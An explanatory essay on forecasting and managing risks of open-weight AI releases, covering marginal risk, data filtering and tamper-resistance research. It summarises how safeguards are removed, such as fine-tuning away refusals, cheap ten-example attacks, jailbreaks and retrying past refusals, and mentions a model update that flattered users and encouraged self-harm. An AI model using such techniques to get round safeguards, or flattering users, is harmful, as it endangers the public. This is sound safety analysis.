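# Forecasting the capabilities and safety profile of open-weight AI models before release

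## What an open-weight release is and what a forecast about one must state

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Most people instead use AI through a chat window or an app, which sends their requests to a model whose parameters the developer keeps on its own machines. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.AI have become particularly important suppliers of open-weight models. Meta published the Llama series, and in August 2025 OpenAI published two models called gpt-oss, its first open weights since 2019.

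A hospital can run an open-weight model without sending patient records to anyone, a small team can adapt it to a language that large developers neglect, and researchers can study its internals. But *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI, points out that a developer can release a closed model's weights at any later date but can never take them back. So anyone weighing the benefits of a particular release against its dangers has to do it beforehand, using a forecast.

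### Weights, training and safeguards

A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that allow it to process inputs and generate outputs (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion of them, and Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gives the download size as 1.56 terabytes. A person can learn almost nothing about what a model can do by reading its weights, and has to run it to find out.

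Developers train a model in two phases. In the first and larger phase, the model learns from trillions of tokens (words and pieces of words) and becomes the base model. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, cite evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in this phase. In the second phase, post-training, the developer trains the base model further so that it follows instructions, works through problems in steps and declines some requests. Anyone who has the weights can then train the model further on their own data, which is called fine-tuning.

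Researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed scoring method. The best models at a given date make up the frontier.

Safeguards can be system-level or model-level. System-level safeguards run outside the model, on the host's computers, and include classifiers that block dangerous requests or answers, usage monitoring, and account bans. Model-level safeguards are built into the weights, usually through refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests. A developer that publishes weights can't impose system-level safeguards on people who run their own copies, and those people can often remove the refusals with further training.

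### Open-weight, open-source and API-only

Journalists and developers often call open-weight models "open source", which is usually wrong. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source software, requires more than weights in version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition. Users must be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. The developer must provide the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

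Licences can fall short of it too. Moonshot AI added a clause to the licence of an earlier model, Kimi K2, requiring any company whose product has more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name prominently. Conditions like this matter to law-abiding businesses, but they don't stop anyone from downloading the file, and the risk depends on whether people can download it.

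Users can reach closed models only through an interface that the developer controls. For programmers this is usually an API (application programming interface), through which their software sends requests to the developer's servers. Bengio and colleagues set out seven levels of access, from models that outsiders can't use at all to models whose weights, data and code are available without restrictions. People often call the four most restricted levels "closed". These include services that let customers fine-tune a model without having its weights.

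Kimi K3 shows why the definition of an open-weight release needs care. Moonshot AI put K3 on its apps and API on 16 July 2026. Its *Kimi K3* (2026), subtitled "Open Frontier Intelligence", presented K3 as an open model and promised the full weights by 27 July. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) called it open-weight in the headline but noted further down that developers could not yet inspect, modify or run it themselves. On 25 July, Hugging Face's *Kimi-K3* (2026), a page on the site where most developers publish their weights, still showed a countdown clock and nothing to download. The weights came out on 27 July, as the news agency WAM's *China’s Moonshot releases breakthrough AI model for free download* (2026) confirms.

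During those eleven days, K3 was a closed model whose weights Moonshot had promised to release. Moonshot could still watch how people used it, cut off accounts, alter the model or change its mind. A model becomes open-weight only when its weights can be downloaded, whatever its developer called it before. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, drew the same line. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes K3 as a model that AISI would test alongside other open-weight models once the weights were public. The release on 27 July did not make K3 open source, because Moonshot kept back its complete training data and parts of the training process, as Digital Trends' *China’s Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download* reported.

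### The stages of a release

A release runs through up to five stages: training, announcement, access through an API, publication of the weights, and the spread of modified copies. A developer can announce a model, open the API and publish the weights in one afternoon, or spread these steps out. Moonshot announced K3 and opened the API on the same day. Z.AI used a staged release for GLM-5.3. It gave the model first to vetted security partners, then to a wider public through an API, and published the weights only after it had finished its safety evaluations.

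The last stage continues indefinitely. Casper and colleagues counted more than 3 million downloads a month for the larger gpt-oss model, and they report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Most users of these copies need no skill, because they can download a version that a competent team has already modified.

A forecast can be useful either before a model is announced or between the announcement and the publication of its weights. In the first period, a forecaster has the developer's earlier releases, the trend of open-weight models against closed ones, and perhaps some public hints about plans. The model may still be in training, so even the developer may not know how it will turn out. In the second period, forecasters have much more evidence, because outsiders can query the model through the API and read the developer's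 test results. With K3, Moonshot admitted that the model trailed the strongest closed models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Hours after launch, Axios also warned that early benchmarks and viral demonstrations might overstate how reliably K3 did real work. Outsiders could not yet test how fine-tuning would change the model.

The later forecast should be more accurate, but it leaves little time to act. For K3 that time was eleven days, and there is none when a developer announces a model and publishes its weights at the same time.

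### Four things a forecast may be about

"How dangerous will the next DeepSeek model be?" is several questions at once, and people slide between them without noticing.

One question is whether and when the weights will be released. This is the easiest question to settle, because the weights are either available to download on a given date or not. The forecaster only has to decide in advance what counts as a release, for instance whether to include a smaller version of the announced model or a download open only to approved users.

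A forecast can also cover how capable the model will be. It then needs to name a measure, since a model's standing depends on what is being tested. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings by a research group that tracks AI progress, puts open-weight models an average of four months behind closed ones on its general capability index (a single score estimated from many benchmarks), and six to seven months behind on hacking skills. The forecast also needs to specify the test conditions. Moonshot AI ran K3 at its highest reasoning effort and, depending on the benchmark, in one of three harnesses, the software that lets a model use tools and carry out long tasks. Someone running the same model at lower effort in another harness may well get a different score.

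A forecast can also cover the safeguards and conduct of the model as released, before anyone modifies it. AISI found that DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused hacking tasks, mostly ones that involved taking apart compiled software, but AISI's testers got past these refusals by retrying a few times. A predicted refusal rate therefore means little without a stated number of attempts. Conduct also includes the decisions a model makes on the user's behalf. Moonshot lists among K3's limitations that the model may make unexpected decisions of this kind when instructions are ambiguous, and tells customers to set explicit limits.

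Worst-case capability, meaning what a competent adversary could get out of the weights after modifying them, is the hardest thing to forecast. Tse and colleagues say developers should judge an open-weight model by this rather than by its behaviour on the day of release, which seems right because modified copies will exist. This capability depends on who the adversary is, and Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users with published tricks, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and actors with resources comparable to the developer's. The differences between these groups are large for a model of K3's size. Moonshot recommends 64 or more specialised chips just to run it, so a full fine-tune is probably beyond a skilled developer with one machine, though not beyond a company or a state.

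Worst-case capability is also hard to establish, because someone has to modify the model and measure the result. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss before release and reported that its adversarially fine-tuned versions did not reach the company's thresholds for high capability. That is useful evidence, but a better-equipped team might still reach those thresholds. A forecast of worst-case capability therefore has to state the attacker's resources as well as the test.

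Shipped safeguards and conduct, together with worst-case capability, make up what the following sections call a model's safety profile.

### What makes a forecast checkable

To be checkable, a forecast needs a quantity, a date, and a named source that settles the matter. "Open models will soon catch up" has none of these, so it can't turn out false. By contrast, FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting company, considered whether an open-weight model will be the single top-ranked model on a major leaderboard for at least 25% of the days in 2027, with ties counting as half a day. The main source is the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. In mid-2026, Claude Fable 5 led that index with 60 points, and the best open-weight model, Z.AI's GLM-5.2, had 51.

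This is a good question, but it leaves two points unresolved. A quarter of 365 is 91.25, which FutureSearch rounds to 91. With half-days allowed, the total could be exactly 91, just short of the 25% in the question's own wording. The K3 problem also applies here. If a model takes first place on the day its API opens and its weights follow eleven days later, it is unclear whether those eleven days count. They would be about an eighth of the total required, so whoever settles the question needs a rule before the year begins.

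FutureSearch put the probability at 13%. It estimated a chance of roughly 35 to 45% that an open-weight model reaches first place at all, which implies a chance of about 29 to 37% that such a model then accumulates the 91 days. The typical lead on the frontier lasts around seven weeks, so the model would need nearly two typical leads. There is little evidence for either estimate because, by FutureSearch's account, no open-weight model has ever held outright first place on these broad indices. The 13% is therefore a guess, though it can be checked at the end of 2027.

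Other forecasting questions leave less room for dispute. Good Judgment Open's *Which organization's large language model (LLM) will be ranked first* (2025) resolves by the ranking on LMArena, a site where users vote between models' answers, at about 5 p.m. US Eastern time on 13 November 2026. If models from two organisations tie, the one with the higher score wins, or the one with more votes if the scores are also equal. This rule is precise, but it lets one lucky week decide the outcome, whereas a count of days over a year comes closer to measuring a real lead.

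A different risk with loosely worded questions is that they never resolve. *Will there be a frontier open-source AI model* (RyanBeck, will_aldred and NMorrison, 2023), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, asked about 1 January of several successive years. Metaculus resolved it "No" for 2024 and "Yes" for 2025, but annulled it for 2026, so no forecasts for that year counted. "Frontier" and "open-source" each have several meanings, so a question with both in its headline relies heavily on its fine print.

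### Scoring a probability

A forecast of 13% is neither right nor wrong when the answer comes in. Forecasters therefore score probabilities by how far they lay from what happened. The most common measure takes its name from Glenn Brier, a meteorologist who proposed it in 1950. For a yes-or-no question,

Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Take an invented case in which two people forecast whether a developer will publish a model's weights by the end of March:

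| Forecast | Score if the weights appear | Score if they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Ana: 0.9 | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 | (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 |
| Ben: 0.6 | (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 | (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 |

Ana's confidence improves her score a little if she is right and worsens it a lot if she is wrong. Someone who answers 0.5 to every question scores 0.25 on each one.

Squaring the error encourages honest forecasts. If the true chance of the event is *p* and the forecaster states *f*, the expected score is *p*(*f* − 1)² + (1 − *p*)*f*², which simplifies to (*f* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). The first term is zero only when *f* equals *p*, so forecasters can't improve their expected score by stating a probability higher or lower than the one they believe. The second term doesn't depend on the forecast. It is small when the event is nearly certain to happen or not happen, and largest when the chance is 50%. A good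 average score may therefore reflect easy questions, so comparisons are fair only between forecasters who answered the same ones.

Telling skill from luck also takes many questions. FutureSearch's 13% forecast will score either about 0.02 or about 0.76, depending on the outcome, and neither score alone could show whether 13% was a sensible number. Forecasts of a date or a benchmark score can be scored the same way if they are split into yes-or-no questions, such as whether the weights will be released by March, June or September, or whether the benchmark score will be at least 50, 55 or 60.

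## Which controls are lost when weights are published

A developer that publishes a model's weights loses most of the control it would otherwise have after launch, though several controls remain in a weaker form.

| Control | Closed model | After publication |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | The developer can scan requests for signs of misuse | The developer sees nothing of what happens on a private copy |
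| Classifiers | The developer blocks dangerous requests and answers | The developer can publish its classifiers too, but anyone running the model can leave them out |
| Account bans | The developer can check who its customers are and cut them off | People need no account to run a copy |
| Patching | The developer changes the model for everyone at once | The developer can publish a better version, which nobody has to install |
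| Withdrawal | The developer switches the model off | The developer can delete its own download page, but existing copies still work |
| Refusals | The model declines some requests | Refusals come with the weights, but the holder of a copy can remove them |

Everything in the table except refusals depends on requests passing through computers that the developer controls. Many people use open-weight models through hosting firms, which can scan requests and ban customers much as a closed developer does. But AISI points out that nobody can apply such measures to every user once the weights are public. Someone who wants to avoid them can choose a less strict host or run the model privately. Casper and colleagues think developers should release classifiers alongside the weights because businesses that want to protect their customers will leave them on, although malicious users can trivially disable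 them.

Developers lose the ability to patch or withdraw a model once they publish its weights. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with the open-weight gpt-oss, which OpenAI could not have recalled in the same way.

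A larger withdrawal came in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't verify each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Anthropic could comply because it ran the service, but no company could have disabled the models for everyone if their weights had been public.

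Many users choose open weights because the provider can't change or retire a model they depend on. AISI counts this as a benefit.

### The irreversibility argument

The main argument for treating publication more cautiously than an API launch has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Copies of published weights persist, whatever the developer does later.
2. People who hold a copy can remove the safeguards built into it.
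3. So if the developer discovers after publication that the model is more dangerous than it thought, it can't correct the mistake.

The first premise, that published weights can't be recalled, is close to certain for any popular model. Casper and colleagues accept that a developer can make a model much less accessible by no longer offering it, but they know of no reliable way to stop people using and sharing existing copies. Hosting sites don't solve this, because they struggle to find and remove even uploads that break their own rules. However, models become outdated. A model from 2023 still works, but few attackers would use it when better ones are free, so the danger it adds may last only a few years.

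The evidence for the second premise is strong when it comes to refusals. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, trained OpenAI's own gpt-oss until it refused close to 0% of unsafe requests, and it kept its other abilities. This doesn't require a company's resources. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which researchers compromised a model's safety training with ten examples, for less than $0.20. The model was small and old by today's standards, and the cost rises with size, but one team can pay it once and share the result. *TamperBench* (2026) notes that even ordinary fine-tuning with no harmful purpose can destabilise refusals. It is harder for an attacker to give a model knowledge it never acquired.

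After publishing a model's weights, a developer can often still repair errors that hurt the person running the model, but not errors that help that person hurt others. If a hospital runs an open-weight model that gives bad advice about doses, it will want the corrected version and will install it when the developer publishes one. Someone who uses the model to write malware has good reason to keep the old version.

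### Jailbreaks, theft and expensive hardware

Defenders of open weights reply that closed models aren't secure either. People jailbreak them by wording requests to get past the safeguards. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) acknowledges that even heavily protected closed models remain susceptible, and *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) says that easily found jailbreaks defeat even the classifiers guarding these models. *The Open-Weight Paradox* adds that many closed developers sell fine-tuning as a service. The ten-example attack worked on OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo as well as on Meta's open-weight Llama 2, so restricting downloads doesn't remove that weakness.

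Safeguards on closed models also fail, but a jailbreak of a closed model happens on the developer's servers, where the developer may notice it, block it and ban the account. The attacker then has to find another jailbreak. A fine-tuned closed model also stays on those servers, so the developer can still put classifiers around it or delete it. Someone with a private copy of an open-weight model has to remove the refusals only once, and the developer can't interrupt them afterwards. This difference matters more for a long hacking campaign, which gives a closed model's developer many chances to notice, than for a single dangerous answer, which the model may give before anyone looks.

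A thief who copies a closed model's weights has everything that a downloader of an open model has, so the controls on a closed model are only as good as its developer's security. But theft may never happen, whereas publication makes the weights available to everyone. A government that stole a model might also keep it to itself. Theft therefore seems to matter most to people who worry mainly about hostile states, and least to those who worry about criminals or lone individuals.

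Few people own machines that can run the largest open-weight models, but people can rent them. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI, a testing centre within the US standards agency NIST, downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran the model on cloud servers. Running costs can also be low. AISI estimated that one long simulated cyberattack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, against about $85 with two closed Claude models. These figures use the developers' advertised prices. A person who wants privacy would have to rent whole machines, which probably costs more.

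Hardware requirements keep hobbyists from privately running a model the size of Kimi K3 and push other users towards hosts that can monitor them. But this protection may not last. Wallace and colleagues expected that, if progress continued at a similar pace, even small open models might reach the level that OpenAI classes as high risk.

### What withdrawal is worth: an invented example

A small calculation shows how these replies affect the argument. All the numbers in it are invented. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a new model has a dangerous ability which its developer's tests missed. If it does, misuse costs society $20 million for every month that attackers can use the model. Then

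expected loss = chance of a missed danger × harm per month × months of exposure

and each month of exposure adds 0.05 × $20 million = $1 million. With a closed model, the developer takes three months to notice the problem and one more to withdraw the model. With an open-weight model, attackers go on using copies for 36 months, until defenders have adapted.

| Invented case | Equivalent months of full exposure | Expected loss |
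|---|---|---|
| Closed, withdrawn after four months | 4 | $4 million |
| Closed, patched after four months, but a quarter of the misuse continues through jailbreaks | 4 + ¼ × 32 = 12 | $12 million |
| Closed, withdrawn after four months, with a 10% chance that thieves leak the weights at launch | 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 36 = 7.2 | $7.2 million |
| Open-weight | 36 | $36 million |
| Open-weight, where hardware costs prevent half the misuse | ½ × 36 = 18 | $18 million |

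Jailbreaks, theft and hardware costs all reduce the difference in expected loss between open-weight and closed models, but with these numbers none of them eliminates it. In the simplest comparison, the expected loss is nine times higher for the open-weight model, whatever chance of a missed danger and monthly harm the two models share. A developer that publishes weights would therefore have to cut its chance of missing a danger from 5% to about 0.6% to face the same expected loss as one that can withdraw its model.

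Other assumptions would give a different answer. If all the harm came from one catastrophic attack in the first month, withdrawing the model in the fourth month would prevent none of it, and open and closed models would do equally badly. If attackers could get the same help from a model already in circulation, the new model would pose little marginal risk, and the harm added each month would fall towards zero. The calculation also ignores the benefits of publishing. Still, it shows why a developer that publishes weights needs to know much more about the model beforehand.

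### Estimating the worst case before release

That knowledge has to cover worst-case capability, which tests of the released model don't measure. CAISI says its safeguard results for GLM-5.2 are a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because its staff only used prompts to try to get around the refusals and didn't test a version of the model without refusals.

To estimate the worst case, a developer has to attack its own model before release. It decides how much money, skill and data to assume the attacker has, then modifies a nearly finished copy of the model as that attacker might. It tests the modified model for dangerous skills and compares the scores with those of human experts and other models, and with any danger threshold it has set. The estimate can still be too low, since attackers have years to improve their methods on the same weights.

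Developers rarely report testing open-weight models with adversarial fine-tuning before release. When the survey by Casper and colleagues appeared in a journal in March 2026, they knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported such tests.

### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical expertise, strong training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialised data and millions of dollars to spend on computing. This attacker could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could train it much further. The team studied the larger of the two gpt-oss models and used OpenAI's most effective in-house training methods.

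OpenAI's researchers made one version of gpt-oss that no longer refused requests, and trained others to be as capable as possible in biology or hacking. The biology version could search the web. They left out AI self-improvement, a third danger that the company tracks, because they judged gpt-oss to be far from a high level of capability in it.

The comparison models were three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and OpenAI's closed model o3, which OpenAI had judged below its "High" threshold in both biology and hacking. In biology, "High" means giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The biology tests used a version of o3 without refusals, as a stand-in for what an attacker might get by jailbreaking a closed model. The comparison is therefore still useful even if jailbreaks can remove all of a closed model's refusals.

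In biology, the modified gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the other three. It remained well short of human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. On outside tests run with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 and roughly three to five points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing. It was generally the strongest of the open-weight models tested. But on most of the biology tests, some existing open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss as released.

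One gpt-oss result shows why a developer should test modified versions of a model as well as the released one. On long-form questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while human experts scored about 20%. After the extra training, the model scored higher than the experts.

By contrast, training the model on 264 hacking exercises raised its score on professional-level exercises so little that the difference could have been chance. Every version scored below o3, and no model, including o3, completed any simulated-network scenario without hints. The released gpt-oss had never refused the hacking tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. It failed mostly because of general weaknesses, such as managing its time badly or abandoning promising approaches too early, which the training did little to fix. Other ways of improving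 its performance added at most four percentage points.

OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to what open-weight models could do in biology but would not significantly advance the frontier, and it published the weights. OpenAI had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the study has much in its favour. It assumed a well-funded attacker, and the team gave the other open-weight models no similar extra training, which made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it probably was.

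Wallace and colleagues acknowledge their study's weaknesses: small training sets, simple tools, and no attempt to teach the model the biology that OpenAI had filtered out of its original training data. Their result is also specific to gpt-oss, a model from August 2025. CAISI judged GLM-5.2, released ten months later, to be similar in hacking skill to the closed Claude Opus 4.6, so the reassuring result for gpt-oss may not apply to newer models.

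### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the weights

Refusals are easy to remove because the model still has the underlying knowledge. An alternative is to remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. Some were trained on unfiltered data, and others on data from which documents related to biological threats had been removed. The strictest filter used only a list of terms and removed about 8% of the documents in the main training phase. A gentler version used a small classifier to recheck some of the flagged documents. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing as training.

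The filtered models did much worse than unfiltered ones on questions about biological threats and about as well on everything else. The team tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, over about 10,000 steps (small updates to the weights). The filtered models resisted this fine-tuning more than ten times as well as models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after training. Fine-tuning on harmless text quickly undid those later safeguards but had no effect on the filtered models' knowledge of biological threats.

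This is the most encouraging result on safeguards for open weights, but it has limits. The models were small and not competitive even for their size, and the team used test questions about knowledge as a proxy for dangerous skills. Filtered models could also use dangerous information when someone supplied it, such as through a search tool. Adding a later safeguard helped, but nothing the team tried withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied information. Filtering also seems to work for precise knowledge but not for tendencies such as producing abusive text, which a model can pick up from almost anywhere.

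Ten thousand steps also takes less computing than it might seem. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that someone who already had suitable data could reverse the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* for under $100 of computing. Getting that data may be the real obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues note that the stand-in dataset and tests they used cost over $200,000 to make, and they expect truly hazardous data to be harder to assemble. But nobody yet knows how much of it an attacker would need, or how good it would have to be.

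OpenAI had tried a milder form of filtering on gpt-oss, roughly halving the amount of several biology-related datasets. The model still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability that had not had this treatment. This result doesn't contradict *Deep Ignorance*, because halving the data on a subject is far from removing it. But it does mean that a developer's claim to have "filtered" its data is not very informative unless the developer also says how much it removed.

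Rathi and Radford (2026) provide evidence on whether filtering would work for larger models. They removed individual tokens from the training data, where earlier work had removed whole documents, and used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. After filtering, their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. The effect grew with model size, and the filtered models were ten times more resistant to adversarial fine-tuning than models treated with a leading method for removing knowledge after training.

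Maiwald and colleagues, some of whom work at AISI, studied models trained on protein sequences, which biologists use to predict how proteins behave. They removed viral proteins from the training data and trained models of up to 3 billion parameters. Here too, filtering had a greater effect on larger models. As the models got bigger, the filtered ones improved only about a third as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but nearly as much for other proteins. Much of the lost performance was on a single family, the retroviruses, so the protection was uneven.

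Then the team fine-tuned the models on the sequences it had removed, which restored the lost performance. The most expensive case cost between $47 and $79 in computing. The sequences were also easy to get because they came from a standard public database. The defender is therefore worse off than in *Deep Ignorance*, where the attacker may have to assemble the data at great expense.

The cost of undoing the filtering rose with model size, roughly in proportion between the two largest models. If that continued, which nobody has tested, undoing it in a model a thousand times larger would cost tens of thousands of dollars. That would stop most individuals, but not a company or a state.

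### Training weights to resist change

Other researchers leave the knowledge in and try to train the model so that later fine-tuning fails. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) sensibly counts a defence as successful if the attacker ends up with a model that either won't comply with harmful requests or is no longer generally useful. By this standard, these methods have a poor record. Their inventors often report that the defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. In the tests by other teams that Casper and colleagues looked at, the best defences lasted only several hundred steps, and those that lasted longer tended to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

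Newer work has not shown much improvement in defenses against fine-tuning. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) describes two representative defenses as still brittle under simple variations of known attacks.

*Gradient Immunity* (2026) proposes a compromise in which the developer leaves most of the weights open to change but protects a small part that matters for safety. Its threat model excludes attackers who bypass, replace or retrain the protected part, on the grounds that this costs much more than ordinary fine-tuning. That cost may well deter casual users, but the threat model omits the well-funded attacker whom Wallace and colleagues had in mind. A developer could go further and keep part of the model on its own servers. Casper and colleagues discuss this as a step before full release, but add that attackers can easily reconstruct a small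 hidden part, at least for small models.

### Predicting misuse means predicting capability

If an attacker can remove a model's safeguards for a few dollars, or even a few thousand, those safeguards do little to limit what the attacker can do with it. A forecast of what a competent adversary could do therefore depends mainly on how capable the model will be. A prediction that the next model will refuse 90% of dangerous requests rather than 60% is still useful to anyone worried about ordinary users.

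This holds most simply for hacking. The released gpt-oss was already close to its worst case, because it didn't refuse and extra training barely improved its hacking. Filtering is also less promising here, since attacking and defending software take closely related skills, and Casper and colleagues treat whether filtering can separate them as an open question. So a forecaster can start from the model's expected skill at programming and long tasks, then add a margin for better tools and specialised training. The gpt-oss study suggests a small margin, but it covers only one model, which had already received extensive general training before the study began.

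A released model's biology score can be badly misleading, as the zero for gpt-oss was, so a forecast should be about the model without its refusals. It should also allow for the possibility that the developer removed enough biology from the training data to matter, since this is the one safeguard that might make a model less dangerous than its general ability suggests. Developers often don't publish how much data they filtered, which leaves outsiders unable to tell. Without those details, it is safer to assume that the model's knowledge of biology will keep pace with its general ability, as it did in gpt-oss.

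## Marginal risk: what a release adds to what is already available

A test of worst-case capability covers everything an attacker could do with a model, including things the attacker could already do without it. Marginal risk leaves those out:

marginal risk = expected harm if the weights are published − expected harm if they aren't

A developer either publishes a model's weights or doesn't, so nobody can observe what happens both with and without the release. Anyone estimating marginal risk therefore has to decide what attackers would have used if the model had not been released. Many arguments about open-weight models are disagreements about this baseline.

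### Four baselines for one model

Z.AI's GLM-5.3, whose weights came out in August 2026, shows how much the baseline matters. Most of the evidence about the model concerns exploits, which are working attacks on a software flaw.

If attackers would otherwise have only web search and ordinary hacking tools, nearly all of the model's automated work is new. A skilled person could do much of it by hand, but slowly, and most people couldn't do it at all.

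GLM-5.3 adds less when the baseline is earlier open-weight models, but it still adds a lot. ExploitBench measures how well models attack hardened software. In Z.AI's own tests, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on it, compared with 24.4% for GLM-5.2 and 32.2% for Kimi K3, according to the newsletter article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

The third baseline is a closed model with its safeguards on. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, a study by Anthropic staff, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same techniques never worked on Anthropic's safeguarded Claude models. GLM-5.3 therefore offers a great deal to an attacker whose only alternative is Claude, but attackers can choose whichever capable closed model has the weakest safeguards. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the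 frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Far.ai, a nonprofit, found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two other closed models, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Using Anthropic's own models as the baseline probably makes the marginal risk look larger than a comparison with the whole market would.

Finally, an attacker who had stolen access to a closed model without its safeguards would gain almost nothing from GLM-5.3. Claude Mythos Preview is a closed model that Anthropic offers only to selected organisations because of its hacking skill. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that Mythos Preview built complete exploits in 56 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, while GLM-5.3 did so in 50.

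Each of these baselines fits some group of attackers. A state agency with its own hackers may gain mainly speed from a new open-weight model, while a petty criminal may gain an ability he never had. A sensible way to estimate marginal risk is to compare what each group could do with the model to what it could do with the tools it would otherwise have used, then add up the differences.

### What has changed since 2024

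Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues set out the framework in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They asked anyone claiming that open models pose a risk to first identify the threat and describe the risk and defences that exist without open models. The person should then present evidence of added risk, consider how easily society could defend against it, and state the remaining uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to earlier studies of misuse and concluded that the research was too thin to establish how much risk open models added.

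In July 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on telecommunications policy, used the idea of marginal risk in its report *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. The agency found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out future restrictions, and recommended that the government monitor the risks.

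Models of that period could help a hacker write code, but nobody expected them to build a browser exploit unaided. The evidence now includes tests of whether models can do this, as well as records of real attacks. The closed-model baseline has also changed, because OpenAI and Anthropic now make organisations register before using the models that are best at exploiting software. If these controls work, they increase the marginal risk of open-weight releases, because an attacker who can't get the best closed model has more to gain from an open one that is nearly as good.

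### The rising baseline

The marginal-risk test has a weakness when developers apply it to one release after another. Suppose they publish a model whenever it adds no more than 10% to the harm that existing models already make possible. Suppose also that misuse starts at 100 units of harm a year and each release adds 8%.

| Release | Harm before | Harm after | Increase over the previous baseline | Increase since the start |
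|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 100 | 108 | 8% | 8% |
| 2nd | 108 | 117 | 8% | 17% |
| 3rd | 117 | 126 | 8% | 26% |
| 5th | 136 | 147 | 8% | 47% |
| 10th | 200 | 216 | 8% | 116% |

All ten releases pass the test, yet the harm has more than doubled. A single model that caused the same increase would have failed by a wide margin. The test does not detect the cumulative increase because each model that passes becomes part of the baseline for the next one.

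Assessing each release by its marginal risk can miss the harm that several releases cause together. If two developers are about to publish equally dangerous models, each can truthfully say that its own release adds no risk, given the other. Harm still rises when both publish. OpenAI justified releasing gpt-oss partly on the grounds that other open-weight models already scored at or near its level in biology, and the next developer can now cite gpt-oss in the same way.

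Supporters of the test can reply that harm doesn't just accumulate, because security improves too. If defenders remove 5% of the harm after each release in the example, the total after ten releases is about 129 instead of 216. If they remove 8%, it is about 94. Some defenders are moving fast. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that Firefox 150 fixed 271 vulnerabilities found with an early version of Mythos Preview. An earlier round with a weaker Claude model had led to 22 fixes. But Mozilla has a specialist security team and early access to the best models, and most organisations have neither.

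Supporters of the marginal risk standard can also argue that a developer who holds back won't keep the baseline down if others publish anyway. That is a reasonable defence of one developer's decision, but it is much weaker as advice to a government, which can influence many developers at once and should care about the total risk. A government could also compare each release with a fixed baseline, such as what attackers could do in January 2026. This would reveal slow growth in the total risk, but a rule that relied on it alone would punish the tenth developer for what the first nine did, and might block a release that added almost no risk.

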